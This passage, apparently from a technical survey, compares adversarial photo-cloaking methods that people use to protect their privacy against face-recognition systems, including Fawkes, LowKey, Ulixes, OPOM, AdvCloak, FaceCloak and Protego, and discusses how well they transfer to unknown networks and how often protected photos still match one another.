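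If everyone in a group has 50 clean photos in the gallery and wants protection, these ratios require each member to post 100 to 200 decoys on average, or 250 at the higher ratio. The group does not need to keep track of which photos are clean, because decoys aimed at earlier decoys worked just as well in a second round.

A protector who supplies most of Alice's decoys also risks being mistaken for her, so Evtimov and colleagues want many protectors to share the task. They see the scheme as a way to create plausible deniability and say it is "absolutely not sufficient" for people who need to prevent discovery. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues object that it fails against an operator who uses only old photos, because that gallery contains no decoys.

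### A second identity under the user's control

Shan and colleagues found a similar weakness in Fawkes. They gave the user and the operator the same network and trained the operator's classifier on a mixture of cloaked and clean photos. Once more than 15% of the user's photos were clean, the protection rate dropped below 39%.

Their remedy is a Sybil identity, a second account that the user secretly controls. It shows someone else's face, perhaps a computer-generated one, and its photos are perturbed to move their embeddings close to those of the user's clean photos. The operator's classifier is then trained on two names in the same region, the user's (from the clean photos that leaked) and the Sybil's. It has to separate them, and many new photos of the user fall on the Sybil's side of the boundary.

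With one Sybil identity, the protection rate stayed above 87% when less than 31% of Alice's photos were clean, and above 80% when half of them were. Posting two Sybil photos instead of one for each of Alice's own photos raised protection by 5.5%. Shan and colleagues also considered a user who knows only that the operator has one of four networks. They computed the Sybil photos on all four at once, and average protection stayed above 65% when less than 31% of the photos were clean.

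A Sybil needs no volunteers, and if its face is artificial, no real person gets mistaken for Alice. But these figures measure only how often the classifier's top guess is wrong. An investigator who looks at a list of candidates could still see Alice's name just below the Sybil's, because the Sybil adds only one name to the list. A Sybil also works only if the operator does not discover that the two accounts belong to the same person.

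Protection also depends on how the operator identifies faces. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues compared two methods with all of a user's photos cloaked. A simple classifier on top of a fixed network misidentified at least 93% of the user's clean photos, while a search for the nearest photo misidentified 73–77%. The researchers consider the search more representative of large systems, so the Sybil results probably overstate the protection a user would get against such a system.

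### Keeping a person's photos from forming a cluster

Operators also process photos without names. Software can group them by face, and a name on one photo then identifies the whole group. Cilloni, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Ulixes*, describe a cloaking tool designed to prevent such groups from forming. It builds on the triplet loss, with which developers trained FaceNet, a widely used embedding network. Each triplet contains an anchor photo *a*, a positive photo *p* of the same person and a negative photo *n* of someone else:

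L(*a*, *p*, *n*) = max(‖*f*(*a*) − *f*(*p*)‖ − ‖*f*(*a*) − *f*(*n*)‖ + *m*, 0)

The loss is zero once the anchor is closer to the positive than to the negative by the margin *m*. Ulixes swaps *p* and *n*, so reducing the loss moves Alice's photo away from the original and towards the negative photo. Each step changes a pixel value by at most 0.5% of its range.

To decide which negative photo to use, Cilloni and colleagues cloaked ten photos of each of 25 people and checked all 1,125 pairs that show the same person. FaceNet accepted 91% of these pairs when the photos were clean. When Ulixes used the most distant face as the negative, FaceNet accepted about 40%, and larger margins raised this rate. They suspect the cloaks were moving a person's photos into the same region. Using five randomly chosen negatives per photo lowered the rate to between 21% and 37%.

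With the best method, which used no other face, only 8.4% of pairs still matched. It uses the original photo as both positive and negative, with a tiny offset in the negative to keep the gradient usable. The two distances nearly cancel, and according to Cilloni and colleagues, what remains pushes the photo away from the original in a seemingly random direction. The method is untargeted but doesn't directly maximise the embedding error, so its success at separating photos may come as much from the randomness of the directions as from the size of the shift.

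They then had a program sort 900 photos of 30 people into groups. They measured accuracy as the share of photos in each group that show its most common person, averaged over all groups with more than one photo.

| Photos cloaked | Grouping accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 98–99.9% |
| 10% | 86–91% |
| 50% | 49–62% |
| All | 23–29% |

The ranges cover two datasets and two rules for when to stop merging groups. Partial cloaking helps less than one might think from the table. With half of the photos cloaked, the score is around 50%, which is roughly what one would see if the clean photos were still grouped correctly and only the cloaked ones were grouped incorrectly.

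Ulixes is also meant to protect people whose clean photos are already in the gallery, by perturbing photos they post that an operator may later use as probes. When the gallery held 15 or fewer clean photos per person, the operator identified about 75% of perturbed probes with two candidates, and a far smaller share as the number of candidates grew towards 30.

### Whether perturbed photos still match one another

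Suppose Alice posts perturbed photos under her own name and on an anonymous profile, and an operator uses one collection to search the other. The embedding of each photo may be far from her true embedding, but the search can still link the two profiles if the perturbations moved the embeddings to the same place.

Fawkes is designed to aim all of a user's cloaks at the same target person, so the cloaked photos cluster together. Shan and colleagues plotted the embeddings and found the cloaked photos gathered around the target's. If the operator also has clean photos of the user, the clean and cloaked photos form separate clusters. The distance between the clusters' centres was three standard deviations larger than the average for other people, so an operator could notice it. Choosing a target at an average distance brought the gap to within one standard deviation of normal without lowering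 protection, but the cloaked photos still share a target.

Other cloaks have the same problem. *Protego* (2025) notes that protected photos often form dense clusters, and treats the case where both the probe and the gallery are protected as the hard one. In that case, its method reduced recall on FaceScrub from 72% to 18%.

Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DivTrackee versus DynTracker*, tested an operator who uses such matches to search repeatedly. The operator starts with one photo of the user and searches a collection in which all of the user's photos are perturbed. The operator then adds every photo identified as the user to the gallery and searches again, until a search finds no new photos. With perturbations computed by projected gradient descent, the first search found 28% of the user's photos when it started from a clean photo and 48% when it started from a perturbed one, so the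 perturbed photos matched each other better than they matched a clean photo. Repeating the search raised both figures to about 98%.

They also report final success rates of about 99% against Fawkes and LowKey, but in a different test. In that test, the operator starts with one cloaked photo and searches clean ones, so every photo it adds to the gallery is clean. The results again show the damage that clean photos do, but provide little evidence about whether cloaked photos match one another.

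Fan and colleagues' result may differ so much from the Ulixes results for several reasons. They assume that the user does not know the operator's network, so the perturbations probably moved the embeddings less. They also tracked only one person in this test, and their operator accepts the nearest match without a threshold.

Even if few pairs of photos match, a chain of matches could still link many photos of the same person. If Alice has 30 photos and 8.4% of pairs match, each photo matches 2.4 of the others on average, which may be enough to link most of them. However, after Ulixes had cloaked the photos, FaceNet also matched 2.7% of pairs that showed different people. At that rate, each of Alice's photos would match about 27 of 1,000 cloaked photos of strangers. An operator would need a stricter threshold to exclude these, which would also remove some correct matches.

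Fan and colleagues attribute their result to a lack of diversity among the perturbations. For DiffAM, a tool that adds computer-generated makeup, giving every photo a different target lowered the final success rate from 98% to 80%. An untargeted search has no shared target, but it favours the directions the network is most sensitive to, and these may be similar for many photos of the same person. A user who wants to keep two profiles from being linked therefore can't rely on a large embedding error alone and should also check the perturbed photos against one another.

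### What a known network can settle

A perturbation's success on a known network is roughly the most it can achieve on other networks. The solo test shows that a very small budget can hide a person from an Inception-ResNet, but it does not measure how much of the effect would carry over to another network. The result therefore applies better to a stalker who downloads a public network than to a company with a private one.

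The failures are more general. A clean photo in the gallery that the user can't change defeats the perturbation on any network that recognises clean photos well, even if the user knows the network. Today's leading systems recognise clean photos better than the network in these experiments, which returned the right person first in about 90% of searches without decoys.

The tests also simplify the operator's system in ways unrelated to transfer. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues used photos already aligned and of a fixed size, so they did not test the cloaks against unknown preparation steps. Evtimov and colleagues took probes and gallery photos from the same collection, and acknowledge that surveillance photos may vary more. Their searches also had no match threshold. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (2026) includes a stricter test, in which a perturbation succeeds only if the photo matches none of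 the person's other photos. It also sets the threshold separately for each gallery size, usually so that 1% of comparisons with strangers produce a false match.

A user who has the operator's network can run such a test before posting any photos. The result holds only until the operator changes the network, and by then the photos are already in the gallery.

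## Experiments on transfer to unknown networks

Most tools for perturbing photos rely on transfer. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists 43 filters that people could apply to photos to protect their privacy, mostly against face recognition, and classifies 37 of them as designed for networks the user can't inspect.

Transfer is possible because networks that learn the same task from similar photos become sensitive to some of the same faint patterns, which people ignore. But each network has sensitivities of its own. Suppose two changes to a photo use up the same budget. The first raises D, the squared embedding error, by 1.0 on the surrogate but only 0.1 on the operator's network, because it exploits a quirk of the surrogate. The second raises D by 0.9 on both. A search on the surrogate picks the first change, which hardly transfers. If the user adds a second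 surrogate without the quirk, the first change raises D by an average of (1.0 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.55 over the two surrogates and the second by an average of 0.9, so the search picks the second change, which transfers.

Zhong and Deng (2020), in *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attack against Deep Face Recognition*, found that a search for perturbations became too specific to its surrogate. They perturbed photos of 100 people to match photos of other people. After every round, they measured the distance to the target on the surrogate and on three networks with the same architecture but different training photos. With plain gradient steps, the distance fell steadily on the surrogate but stayed larger on the other three networks. Running the search for up to 1,500 rounds instead of 13 hardly changed how often the perturbations worked on other networks.

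### LowKey's objective, term by term

LowKey uses several surrogates and also tries to anticipate how the operator will process the photo. For an original photo *x*, it looks for the perturbed photo *x*′ that maximises

(1 / 2*n*) Σᵢ [ ‖*f*ᵢ(A(*x*)) − *f*ᵢ(A(*x*′))‖² + ‖*f*ᵢ(A(*x*)) − *f*ᵢ(A(G(*x*′)))‖² ] / ‖*f*ᵢ(A(*x*))‖ − α · LPIPS(*x*, *x*′)

The sum runs over *n* = 4 surrogates *f*ᵢ. Cherepanova and colleagues trained two 152-layer architectures, ResNet-152 and IR-152, each once with the ArcFace loss and once with CosFace.

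The first squared distance is the untargeted objective from the theory section. Dividing by the length of the original embedding only partly prevents a surrogate with long embeddings from dominating the average. The formula squares the distance but not the length, so a surrogate with embeddings twice as long still counts twice as much. The formula also rewards making an embedding longer without changing its direction, which doesn't help against an operator who compares directions.

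The second distance applies a Gaussian blur, G, to the perturbed photo before computing its embedding. The blur removes fine pixel noise, so the search has to find smoother changes that survive it. Evtimov and colleagues needed a random start because the first distance has zero gradient at the original photo. Blurring the original normally changes its embedding a little, so the second distance has a nonzero gradient there and the search can start at *x* itself.

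A stands for face detection, alignment and resizing. The program can compute gradients through these steps, so it perturbs the photo at its original size while measuring the effect on the crop a recogniser would see. An operator's detector may crop the face differently, and Cherepanova and colleagues warn that this difference matters more for very large photos.

LPIPS measures visible change by comparing how an object-recognition network responds to the two photos, which matches human perception better than pixel differences do. Its weight α is 0.05. The penalty covers the whole photo so that no box-shaped edge appears around the face. Pixel values have no cap, so some photos change more than others. The program takes 50 sign steps, which averaged 32 seconds per photo on a 2018 graphics card, compared with 54 seconds for Fawkes.

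### LowKey's laboratory results

Cherepanova and colleagues tested LowKey on the four surrogates and four 50-layer versions of them. The 100 people they protected came from FaceScrub, and the probes were clean photos of the same people. The table gives rank-50 accuracy, so lower numbers mean better protection.

| Perturbation computed on | Tested on a network used to compute it | Tested on other networks |
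|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean photos) | – | 96.7–96.8% |
| One network | 0.1–0.9% | 1.5–53.0% |
| Four networks together | 0.6–5.5% | 2.4–4.2% |

Perturbations made with a single surrogate network worked nearly all the time in the best case and little more than half the time in the worst. They transferred better within an architecture family, and 152-layer surrogates generally did better than 50-layer ones. Perturbations from the IR-152 network trained with CosFace reduced the average accuracy of the seven other networks to 9.5%, but those from the same architecture trained with ArcFace left it at 34%, about the same as those from the much smaller IR-50 trained with ArcFace. A user would have had no obvious way to know in advance which surrogate was better.

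The ensemble removed most of this risk, and its worst result was on one of its own members. However, the four networks outside it used the same two losses and the same two designs with fewer layers, and Cherepanova and colleagues trained all eight networks on the same collection, MS-Celeb-1M. The 2.4–4.2% therefore shows that an ensemble transfers to smaller, similar networks, but is much weaker evidence about a company's private network with its own design and training photos.

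The same paper reports less favourable results on UMDFaces, another collection of web photos, where the ensemble left a rank-50 accuracy of 4.5–15.1%. Cherepanova and colleagues attribute the difference to the smaller gallery, which has fewer other people who could fill the first 50 places. When they raised α from 0.05 to 0.08 to make the changes less visible, accuracy rose to between 12% and 27%. Much of LowKey's protection thus depends on changing the photo fairly visibly.

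At its strongest setting, Fawkes lowered rank-1 accuracy on the eight networks from about 96% to 71–78%. Rank-50 accuracy stayed above 96%, so the right person was almost always still among the first 50 matches.

### Architecture and training photos

In *FACESEC*, Tong, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested separately how much it helps a user to know the operator's architecture and to know its training photos. They used classifiers that recognise 100 people on a fixed list, with one test photo per person, and limited the change to 8 out of 255. For a user who didn't know the architecture, they computed the perturbation on an ensemble of four other architectures. The table shows how often the classifier failed to identify the person.

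| Operator's classifier | User knows neither | Training photos only | Architecture only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace | 40% | 51% | 93% | 94% |
| FaceNet | 83% | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| ArcFace, 18 layers | 87% | 92% | 97% | 100% |
| ArcFace, 50 layers | 87% | 90% | 81% | 99% |
| ArcFace, 101 layers | 81% | 78% | 86% | 96% |

Tong and colleagues conclude that architecture matters significantly more than training photos. For pixel perturbations, this is clear only for the first two classifiers. The differences for the three ArcFace networks are mostly small, and with 100 test photos, a gap of a few points could be due to chance. Using an ensemble of other architectures seems to make up for much of what the user doesn't know about the target network.

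Tests on embedding networks are more relevant here, and they showed weaker transfer. Perturbations made without knowledge of the operator's network caused 26% of photos to fail on VGGFace and 55% on FaceNet. A photo failed if its similarity to a gallery photo of the same person dropped below a threshold that one in a thousand pairs of photos of different people would pass. The test favored the user, because the program pushed the embedding away from that same gallery photo, which a user would rarely have. Tong and colleagues find embedding networks more vulnerable than classifiers overall, but the VGGFace and FaceNet results suggest the opposite for pixel perturbations.

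These rates are far below LowKey's, which hid people in more than 95% of rank-50 searches on networks outside its ensemble. However, LowKey doesn't cap pixel changes, its test networks were trained on the same photos as the surrogates, and it only had to make 50 strangers' photos in a very large gallery rank ahead of the person's own. Tong and colleagues' result is probably closer to what a user could expect from a small pixel change on an unrelated network of that period.

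### Random transformations and dropout

A user with only one surrogate can still use random transformations, in which the program slightly shifts, rotates or rescales the photo before computing each gradient. Perturbations that work across many versions of the photo then accumulate, while those that need every pixel in exactly the right place gain little. In Zhong and Deng's tests, adding random noise to the photo instead had little effect.

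Zhong and Deng's own method, DFANet, varies the surrogate. In each round it sets a random selection of every convolutional layer's outputs to zero, a technique called dropout that is normally used in training. The layer passes on *M* × *o*, where *o* is its output, *M* is a random mask of zeros and ones, and the multiplication is entry by entry. The program computes the gradient with the same mask, then draws a new one for the next round. Over 1,500 rounds, it therefore uses 1,500 slightly different networks without extra training. Dropping about a tenth of the outputs worked best for a ResNet-50. With much less dropout, the networks were too similar to help. With much more, they could no longer recognise faces, which made their gradients useless.

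The next table shows results for impersonation when each pixel value could change by at most 10 out of 255. The surrogates and the tested network were all ResNet-50s trained on different photos. An attack succeeded if the photo matched the chosen target at a threshold that one in a thousand pairs of strangers would pass. Two of the rows use momentum, which carries over part of the gradients from earlier rounds to keep the search direction steadier.

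| Method | Surrogate trained on VGGFace2 | Surrogate trained on CASIA-WebFace |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient steps | 32% | 5% |
| With dropout | 76% | 26% |
| With momentum and transformations | 78% | 50% |
| With all three | 86% | 64% |

Every aid helped, but the choice of surrogate still mattered. The weaker one reached 64% with all the aids, less than the stronger one achieved with dropout alone. (CASIA-WebFace is the smaller collection, with about half a million photos against 3.3 million.)

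To test dodging, Zhong and Deng perturbed half of the photos in two collections and compared them with clean photos on nine networks that differed from the surrogate in training photos, loss or architecture. They left out pairs in which both photos were perturbed, because a method that adds one pattern to every photo can make such pairs look alike. DFANet lowered recognition more than the two rival methods they tested. One of these adjusts how gradients pass through the surrogate, and the other adds the same pattern to all photos. They report the results as curves across thresholds rather than as a single dodging rate.

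They also built a test set, TALFW, from 3,000 pairs of photos of the same person and 3,000 pairs of different people. They perturbed photos so that a network would reject the same-person pairs and accept the others. The accuracy of a 100-layer ArcFace network fell from 99.8% to 63.5%, where guessing would give 50%. The network made about 2,190 wrong decisions, but its accuracy doesn't show how many were successful dodging. These errors could all be false matches between strangers, or they could include up to 73% of the same-person pairs.

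### Blur and file compression

A perturbation may stop working when a website compresses the photo or the operator smooths it. Cherepanova and colleagues blurred the perturbed photos before recognition and compared LowKey with a version that lacked the blur term. Rank-50 accuracy recovered to 65–79% against the version without the term, but was only 3–10% against LowKey. Blurring also lowered the operator's rank-1 accuracy on clean photos from about 96% to between 84% and 90%, although it did not lower rank-50 accuracy.

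LowKey's developers tested JPEG compression only on commercial services, where it weakened the perturbations very slightly. Zhong and Deng's perturbations were more fragile. On TALFW, an undefended ResNet-50 judged 54% of pairs correctly, which rose to 74% after strong JPEG compression (quality 20 out of 100) and 78% after blurring. Each step lowered accuracy on clean pairs by at most about a quarter of a percentage point, so an operator could apply it to every photo in this kind of test. The two papers used different networks and pixel changes, but the greater resilience of LowKey's perturbations is consistent with its design, which rewards changes that survive blurring. According to Zhang and colleagues, several later methods place the perturbation in coarser patterns of the image for the same reason.

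### Why impersonation does not guarantee dodging

Much of the evidence on transfer comes from impersonation tests, which measure whether an altered photo of Alice matches Bob. A photo that matches Bob may still match Alice, because an embedding can be close enough to two people to match both. A match with Bob would rule out Alice only if the network were a classifier that gives one name per photo.

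Suppose that Alice's embedding is at right angles to a stranger's, and that two photos match if their embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.4, which means they are at most 66.4 degrees apart. If a perturbation turns Alice's embedding straight towards the stranger's, her photo starts to match the stranger after 90 − 66.4 = 23.6 degrees but keeps matching her own original until 66.4 degrees, so between those angles it matches both. A perturbation that turns the embedding past both angles on the surrogate may turn it less on the operator's network, where the photo would then match the stranger but also still match Alice.

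*Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested impersonation perturbations from seven existing methods, including DFANet, and measured how often a network no longer matched the perturbed photo to its original. This dodging rate was usually above 90% on the surrogate, but between 0% and 18% on other networks. On those networks, DFANet reached at most 2.3%, although it had done so well at impersonation in Zhong and Deng's tests.

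Their remedy, Adv-Pruning, first computes a perturbation optimised for both goals. It then removes the smallest pixel changes, which contribute least, and replaces them with changes that favour dodging. The table shows the results with a small network, MobileFace, as the surrogate.

| Objective | Average impersonation on other networks | Dodging on IR152 | Dodging on FaceNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation only | 25.6% | 2.2% | 18.2% |
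| Impersonation and dodging | 26.0% | 3.9% | 26.5% |
| Adv-Pruning | 26.3% | 5.4% | 32.5% |

Adv-Pruning clearly helps, but most photos still matched their originals. These rates probably understate protection in ordinary use, where the perturbed photo is compared with a new photo that resembles it less than the original does. The combined objective in the second row also gave impersonation six times the weight of dodging, although someone who only wants to hide doesn't need to impersonate anyone. Tong and colleagues aimed only at dodging and reached 55% on FaceNet with a smaller pixel cap, although they used more surrogates and an easier comparison. The dodging rate is therefore the relevant measure for a user choosing a method to avoid recognition.

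### Changes made with generative models

Perturbations can also be made with an image generator, which produces a whole face from a compact code. A small change to the code can alter the skin, hair or expression coherently, whereas a pixel perturbation adds a pattern on top of the photo. Le and Carlsson's *StyleAdv* uses StyleGAN2, a generator trained on portraits. It finds the code that best reproduces the user's photo, then adjusts that code to increase the embedding error, with penalties for visible change. A second version leaves the code unchanged and perturbs the details that the generator failed to reproduce.

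When StyleAdv's edits were aimed at another person, with an ArcFace network as the surrogate, they hid the original identity from four other networks in 84–100% of cases but produced a match with the target far less often. This is the reverse of what Zhou and colleagues found, and the stopping rule probably explains much of the difference. StyleAdv checks the photo on the tested network a few times and stops once the photo no longer matches the original, even if it does not yet match the target. Because of these checks, the success rates do not measure transfer alone. A user who can't query the operator's network has to run the checks on a substitute network.

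The generated edits remained effective after ordinary processing. For the second version, JPEG compression reduced the average distance between the embeddings of the original and edited photos only from 0.42 to 0.41.

More recent work mostly uses diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. *DiffAttack* (Ahmadieh and Karimian, July 2026) uses Stable Diffusion 2.1, a latent diffusion model, which works on a compressed version of the image. The program compresses the user's photo, adds a fixed amount of noise, and has the model remove the noise and rebuild the photo. It then computes the embeddings of the result on several surrogates. It uses the gradient from these embeddings to update a small set of weights added to the model (a technique called LoRA), while the original weights stay fixed. After 45 steps, the model rebuilds the photo as a face that looks like the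 user but has an embedding close to a chosen stranger's.

The objective has three parts. The first pulls the embedding towards the target until the two match, the second keeps it moving in the direction from the user to the target, and the third penalises similarity to the user. The third part should help with dodging, but Ahmadieh and Karimian measure success only by whether the photo matches the target. Their threshold is also lenient, since one in a hundred pairs of strangers would pass it. A lower threshold makes impersonation easier and dodging harder, as the geometry above shows.

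DiffAttack succeeded in 85% of cases on average across four networks and two collections of photos. The paper gives two different descriptions of the surrogates, so FaceNet is the only network that DiffAttack clearly had not used. Its success rate on FaceNet was 62.6%. DiffAttack beat the best pixel-noise method by 15 percentage points on average but by only four to five on FaceNet. DiffAIM, a diffusion method from 2025, did slightly better on FaceNet, with 68% and 64% on the two collections. The newest generators have therefore improved transfer to this unseen network much less than the average suggests.

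DiffAttack changes pixels more than TIP-IM, a method that adds pixel noise. Ahmadieh and Karimian report signal-to-noise ratios of 24.5 decibels for DiffAttack and 33.2 for TIP-IM, which correspond to typical changes of about 15 and 6 out of 255. DiffAttack still scores better on structural similarity, at 0.961 against 0.924, because its changes follow the shape and lighting of the face instead of looking like grain. A limit on pixel changes is therefore a poor way to compare the two kinds of change.

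The filters' protection is also hard to compare because, as Zhang and colleagues note, researchers often test them with different networks, photos and preprocessing. Zhou and colleagues and Ahmadieh and Karimian both use FaceNet, but Zhou and colleagues set a threshold that one in a thousand pairs of strangers would pass, while Ahmadieh and Karimian allow one in a hundred. A user can learn more by leaving one available network out of the ensemble and checking whether it still matches the perturbed photos to clean ones.

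## One perturbation for all photos of a person

LowKey needs about half a minute on a graphics card for each photo, which is slow for someone with thousands of photos and impractical on a phone. Several tools instead compute one perturbation per person, called a mask, and add it to every photo. In *Personalized Privacy Protection Mask Against Unauthorized Facial Recognition*, Chow, Hu and colleagues (2024) measured 0.0076 seconds to add a finished mask to a face, compared with 105 seconds for methods that optimise each photo separately.

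A shared mask is a compromise because the network's most sensitive directions differ between photos. Suppose a perturbation in one direction raises D, the squared embedding error, by 1.0 on Alice's first photo and 0.2 on her second, while another direction raises it by 0.7 and 0.9. Separate perturbations can use the better direction for each photo, for an average of 0.95. A shared mask uses the same direction for both, so its best average is 0.8. On a known network with the same budget, a shared mask can therefore at best equal separate perturbations.

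On an unknown network, though, a shared mask can protect better than perturbations made for each photo, because a mask that has to work on many photos can't depend on the quirks of one. Chow and colleagues found that their masks protected better than Fawkes and TIP-IM, with the same perturbation budget, on networks that none of the tools had used. They also chose their surrogates carefully, so sharing a mask across photos may explain only part of the advantage.

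### Moving away from a whole set of embeddings

Zhong and Deng introduced these masks in OPOM (One Person One Mask, 2022). A simpler method would push each masked photo away from its own clean embedding. But this can move the embedding of one photo of Alice to where another clean photo of her already is. OPOM instead pushes every masked photo away from H, a model of all the embeddings that the person's face produces:

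maximise (1 / *n*) Σᵢ dist(*f*(*x*ᵢ + δ), H) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The program averages the gradient over the user's *n* photos and steps in the direction of its sign, as in projected gradient ascent. H can be the class centre, the affine hull or the convex hull of the *n* embeddings. The class centre is their average. The affine hull contains every weighted sum of them whose weights add up to 1, including sums with negative weights. The convex hull contains only those sums whose weights are all between 0 and 1. For two photos, the class centre is the midpoint between the embeddings, the convex hull is the line segment that joins them, and the affine hull is the whole line through them.

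A simplified example, which ignores the scaling to length 1, shows how the choice of objective matters. Alice's two embeddings are at (0, 0) and (1, 0). One mask moves both by 1 along the line through them, and another moves both by 0.8 at right angles to that line. The table gives the average distance under each objective. Its last column shows the protection rates that Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2023) measured in *AdvCloak* for real masks computed on an ArcFace surrogate.

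| The search moves photos away from | Toy shift along the line | Toy shift across the line | Measured protection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own embeddings | 1 | 0.8 | 65.9% |
| The class centre | 1 | 0.94 | 70.2% |
| The affine hull | 0 | 0.8 | 66.6% |
| The convex hull | 0.5 | 0.8 | 71.3% |

The first two objectives score the shift along the line higher, although it puts Alice's first photo exactly where her second one was. Both hull objectives score the shift across the line higher. In the real test, the convex hull did best, but the affine hull barely improved on the simple method. Liu and colleagues explain that the affine hull can be too large and contain points that don't belong to the person. In the toy example, a shift of 5 along the line would take both photos far from any real photo of Alice, but its score under the affine hull objective would still be zero.

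The choice of H also affects how the search begins. Both hulls contain each photo's own embedding, so the distance is zero for an empty mask and the search needs some noise to start, as it does when moving a photo away from itself. The class centre is normally some distance from every photo's embedding, so the search has a gradient from the start.

The measured rates come from Privacy-Commons, a set of photos of 500 ordinary people. Liu and colleagues used ten photos of each person to compute the mask and five others to test it. They masked the probe and searched for it in a gallery that contained one clean photo of the person and 10,000 photos of strangers. The results therefore apply to someone whose clean photo is already in the gallery and who masks the photos they post later.

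### Faster masks and better surrogates

AdvCloak replaces the search with a generator, a network that Liu and colleagues trained on photos of other people. In the first stage of training, the generator learns to produce a perturbation for a single photo. In the second, the program averages the generator's outputs for several photos of one person into one mask, and trains the generator until that mask works on all of them. A user can download the trained generator and run it on their own device without uploading any photos. The generator makes a mask in 0.05 seconds, compared with 2.81 seconds for OPOM.

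With an ArcFace surrogate, AdvCloak's best versions reached an average protection rate of 79.8%, against 71.3% for OPOM with the convex hull. Liu and colleagues gave all masks the same overall size, so larger changes don't explain the gain. Most of the gain was on networks whose architecture differed from the surrogate's. On an Inception-ResNet, the rate was 79% for AdvCloak and 57% for OPOM, while OPOM did slightly better on another ArcFace network.

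Chow and colleagues' tool, Chameleon, computes a "P3-Mask" by maximising the average angle between masked and clean embeddings, with a penalty for visible change. It does this on a small group of surrogate networks that tend to fail on different photos. Masks from the most diverse pair protected people in an average of 96% of searches across eight networks, against 73% for the least diverse pair. Both averages include the two networks in the pair. On the other six networks, masks from the most diverse pair protected people in 91% to 97% of searches.

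These figures are not comparable with AdvCloak's. Chow and colleagues masked every gallery photo and left the probes clean, as in the LowKey tests. They also protected only ten celebrities and computed each mask from 78 to 113 photos, far more than many users would want to collect.

### FaceCloak: a mask from one photo

In *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image*, Yahn, Ilhan and colleagues (2026) reduced the number of photos needed to make the perturbation to one, with a tool called FaceCloak.

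1. Compute the ArcFace embedding of the user's photo and pass it to Arc2Face, an image generator that turns such embeddings into photos of a face. It produces eight synthetic photos of the user with different expressions, poses, lighting and clothing.
2. Find two anchors among the faces in a gallery, the one whose embedding is nearest to the user's and the one whose embedding is farthest away.
3. Add the same mask to all eight photos and change it in ten sign steps of 2 out of 255, so that their embeddings move towards the far anchor and away from the near one.
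4. Keep most pixel values within 8 out of 255 of the original, but allow up to 32 in boxes around the eyes, nose and mouth and in places with fine detail, where people notice noise less. The program also learns a weight for each pixel, which scales the mask there.

The loss that step 3 reduces is

(1 / *n*) Σᵢ [ ‖*f*(*s*ᵢ + δ) − *f*(far)‖ − ‖*f*(*s*ᵢ + δ) − *f*(near)‖ ]

where *s*ᵢ are the synthetic photos. FaceCloak is thus no longer purely untargeted. By the triangle inequality, the bracket can't fall below minus the distance between the two anchors, and it reaches that value when the masked photo lands on the far anchor. The second term pushes the photo away from a lookalike, and neither term measures its distance from the user's own embeddings, which is what OPOM maximises. A real user doesn't have the operator's gallery, but could presumably pick anchors from a public collection.

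The synthetic photos seem to be an adequate substitute for real ones. On networks other than the surrogate, masks made from eight synthetic photos worked as well as masks made from eight real ones, and using more than eight helped little.

The next table shows protection on Privacy-Commons, averaged over six networks. Top-1 and top-5 protection are 100% minus rank-1 and rank-5 accuracy. The rival in each row is the best version of AdvCloak. Softmax is the ordinary classification loss without a margin.

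| Surrogate's loss | FaceCloak, top-1 | Next best, top-1 | FaceCloak, top-5 | Next best, top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 85.4% | 79.8% | 79.3% | 71.0% |
| CosFace | 86.7% | 76.8% | 80.6% | 67.3% |
| Softmax | 88.3% | 81.7% | 83.2% | 73.3% |

Much of this lead probably comes from FaceCloak being allowed to change the photos more. Yahn and colleagues copied their rivals' results from earlier papers, and Liu and colleagues had kept AdvCloak's masks within a fixed overall size limit that FaceCloak did not have to meet. Without the boxes, the fine-detail rule and the learned weights, FaceCloak averaged 76.6% over the three surrogates, below AdvCloak's 79.4%. The boxes alone raised the average to 85.8%, and the other two additions together added one more percentage point. Concentrating the change on the eyes, nose and mouth may well help, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect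 of better placement from that of a larger change.

One network also strongly affects the averages. With the ArcFace surrogate, FaceCloak reached 96.9% on a network that Yahn and colleagues call IR50. AdvCloak's figure was 79.0%, but Liu and colleagues measured it on an Inception-ResNet, which may not be the same network. Without this comparison, FaceCloak's average lead shrinks from 5.6 points to about 3. However, FaceCloak had only one real photo, and Yahn and colleagues describe a harder search, in which the gallery contains all of the person's other photos.

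FaceCloak's image quality is mixed compared with TIP-IM's. On 1,000 celebrity portraits, it scored 0.81 for structural similarity, where 1 means identical, and TIP-IM scored 0.92. Its signal-to-noise ratio was close to TIP-IM's at 32.6 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of about 6 out of 255. It did better on LPIPS, the measure LowKey uses, with 0.13 against 0.18 (lower is better). These scores come from a version that computes a new perturbation for each photo, with a basic cap of 12 instead of 8. For shared masks, Yahn and colleagues report that protection on other networks was still close to 70% when they reduced the change enough to reach a structural similarity of 0.95.

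They also tested the masks after adding noise, blur, JPEG compression and changes in brightness and contrast. Protection mostly persisted, though the amount lost varied between networks. None of these operations uses the fact that the mask is the same in every photo.

### Masked photos still match one another

A person's protected photos are more likely to match one another if they share a mask, because the mask tends to move all their embeddings in a similar way. *Protego* found that, with Chameleon, masked photos of a person were about as close to one another as clean ones. FaceCloak moves all of a user's photos towards one anchor, so it probably has the same weakness, though Yahn and colleagues did not test for it.

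Protego adapts its mask to each photo. It learns a texture for the user's face on a flat map, where each point corresponds to a fixed place on the face, such as the tip of the nose. It then bends the texture to fit the pose and expression in the photo. This also avoids the ghostly second face that can appear when a mask made for frontal photos covers a turned head.

To keep the embeddings of masked photos apart, the program maximises the determinant of the matrix of cosine similarities between them. For two photos, the determinant is 1 − cos², which is 0 when the embeddings coincide and 1 when they are at right angles. Recall on FaceScrub was at most about 1% when only the probe or only the gallery was masked. It was 18% when both were masked, so the separation is far from complete.

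### Estimating the mask and subtracting it

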